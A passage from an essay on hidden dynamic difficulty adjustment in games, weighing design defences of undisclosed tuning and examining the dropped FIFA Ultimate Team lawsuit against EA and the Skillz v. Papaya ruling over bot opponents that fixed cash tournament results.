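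### Hidden adjustment as ordinary design

Designers can reasonably defend adjusting games without announcing every change. Players differ in ability, and Sepulveda, Besoain and Barriga (2020), in *Exploring Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in Videogames*, argue that games are most entertaining when the difficulty suits the player. An article on the industry site Game Developer calls dynamic tuning unavoidable and notes that studios have long used simple rules, such as making a stage easier after three defeats. On this view, such adjustments are as much a part of a game's design as its fixed features.

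In an experiment by Cutting and colleagues, difficulty made no clear difference to enjoyment, which weakens the claim about entertainment. The defence is also stronger for a single-player story, where nobody else loses when the game becomes easier and the player has usually not been promised a measurement of skill. In a ranked match or a game for money, hidden help for one player can harm another.

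Full disclosure can also let players exploit the adjustment. Oliveira's fighting agent, for example, is designed to keep its win rate over the last 20 matches within a target range. A player who knew that rule could deliberately lose several unimportant matches to make the next one easier. A designer can avoid this by telling players that the opponent adapts and what result it adapts towards, without publishing the exact rule. The defence therefore justifies adjustment and some secrecy about how it works, but not falsely telling players that no adjustment takes place.

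### The Electronic Arts lawsuit

In November 2020 a class action accused EA of using its patented difficulty adjustment in FIFA Ultimate Team, a football game in which people build teams from packs of players, which they buy without knowing the contents. PC Gamer's *FIFA 'dynamic difficulty' lawsuit dropped after plaintiffs talk to EA's engineers* describes the allegation that the system made footballers perform below their listed abilities, which would push users to buy more packs hoping for better ones.

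EA denied using dynamic difficulty adjustment in Ultimate Team. The plaintiffs voluntarily dropped the case on 11 February 2021, according to PocketGamer.biz's *'Dynamic Difficulty' class-action lawsuit against EA gets dropped*. EA's *Fair Play & Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment* says that the company gave the plaintiffs technical information and access to its engineers, which confirmed that Ultimate Team did not use such a system. The withdrawal supports EA's account, but no court ruled on the evidence.

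EA did own a patent for difficulty adjustment, so the suspicion is understandable. A later patent, *Realtime dynamic modification and optimization of gameplay parameters* (Aghdaie, 2022), describes adjustments that "may not be detectable" by users and are based on predictions of how long someone will keep playing. A patent does not prove that a company used the idea in a particular game. But if players cannot detect an adjustment, they cannot check a company's denial, so they depend on its word or on an outside inspection.

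### Papaya's invented opponents

Papaya Gaming runs mobile games such as Solitaire Cash, in which people pay to enter tournaments for cash prizes. Its rival Skillz sued in 2024 over advertisements that called these tournaments fair and based on skill. From 2019 until late 2023, many of the opponents were bots that did not play the game. Each was a user profile with a score that Papaya's algorithms had assigned.

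In *Skillz Platform Inc. v. Papaya Gaming, Ltd*, Judge Denise Cote (2025) described two kinds of bots. "Liquidity" bots filled empty places so that tournaments finished quickly. "Tailored" bots fixed the player's result. If Papaya wanted someone to finish third, for instance, it made every other entrant a bot and set the bots' scores so that the person would come third however well they played.

*False advertising in online games leads to over $700 million award* (2026), a law blog post, summarises the trial evidence in the light most favourable to Skillz. Tailored bots operated in more than 630 million of the 2.6 billion tournaments that Papaya hosted from 2021 to 2024, or about a quarter. Papaya could use them to let a player win after a losing streak and so encourage the player to enter more tournaments. Over half of its human players at least once met tailored bots designed to make them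 lose. Papaya advertised $6.7 billion in prizes, but because of the bots it paid customers only about $2 billion.

Papaya's tournaments could pass for fair in the other two senses, since every entrant seemed to play under the same rules and the company said it matched people of similar skill. They could do so only because Papaya concealed its bots. It told complaining customers more than 200 times that it did not use bots, and assured one that controlling tournaments manually "would not be fair to other players".

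Papaya argued that skill still mattered more than chance in its tournaments, and that it made less money from sessions with bots because bots pay no entry fee. The fee argument does not account for players who might enter again after a quick result or a timely win. Papaya's founder, Oriel Bachar, says in Globes' *Papaya founder fights for the future of his gaming empire* that the company acted "with pure intentions" and that the court prevented it from presenting critical evidence.

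In April 2026 a jury awarded Skillz $420 million in damages. In July, Cote instead ordered Papaya to hand over $719 million in unjust profits. PocketGamer.biz's *US court restricts Papaya Gaming from moving assets outside the country* (2026) reports that Papaya has appealed.

The judgment does not outlaw bots or hidden adjustment. Cote refused to ban Papaya from using bots because the case concerned false advertising, not bots themselves. She also refused to make Papaya show its users, for six months, a notice about its past conduct, partly because nobody had established how many current players had seen the false advertisements. The ruling gives companies a strong reason not to describe a fixed tournament as a fair contest between people, but a company that makes no such claim about a free game would have much less to fear from it.

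The Papaya case also offers some evidence of how people react to suspected adjustment. Some of the players who complained about bots asked the company to close their accounts. These players had staked money and were suspicious enough to write in, so they probably objected more strongly than the average player. It is also unclear how much they objected to the bots themselves, to fixed results, or to being lied to. An experiment could separate these reactions by giving all players the same adaptive opponent, telling only some of them beforehand, and comparing how much each group enjoyed the game and whether they came back.
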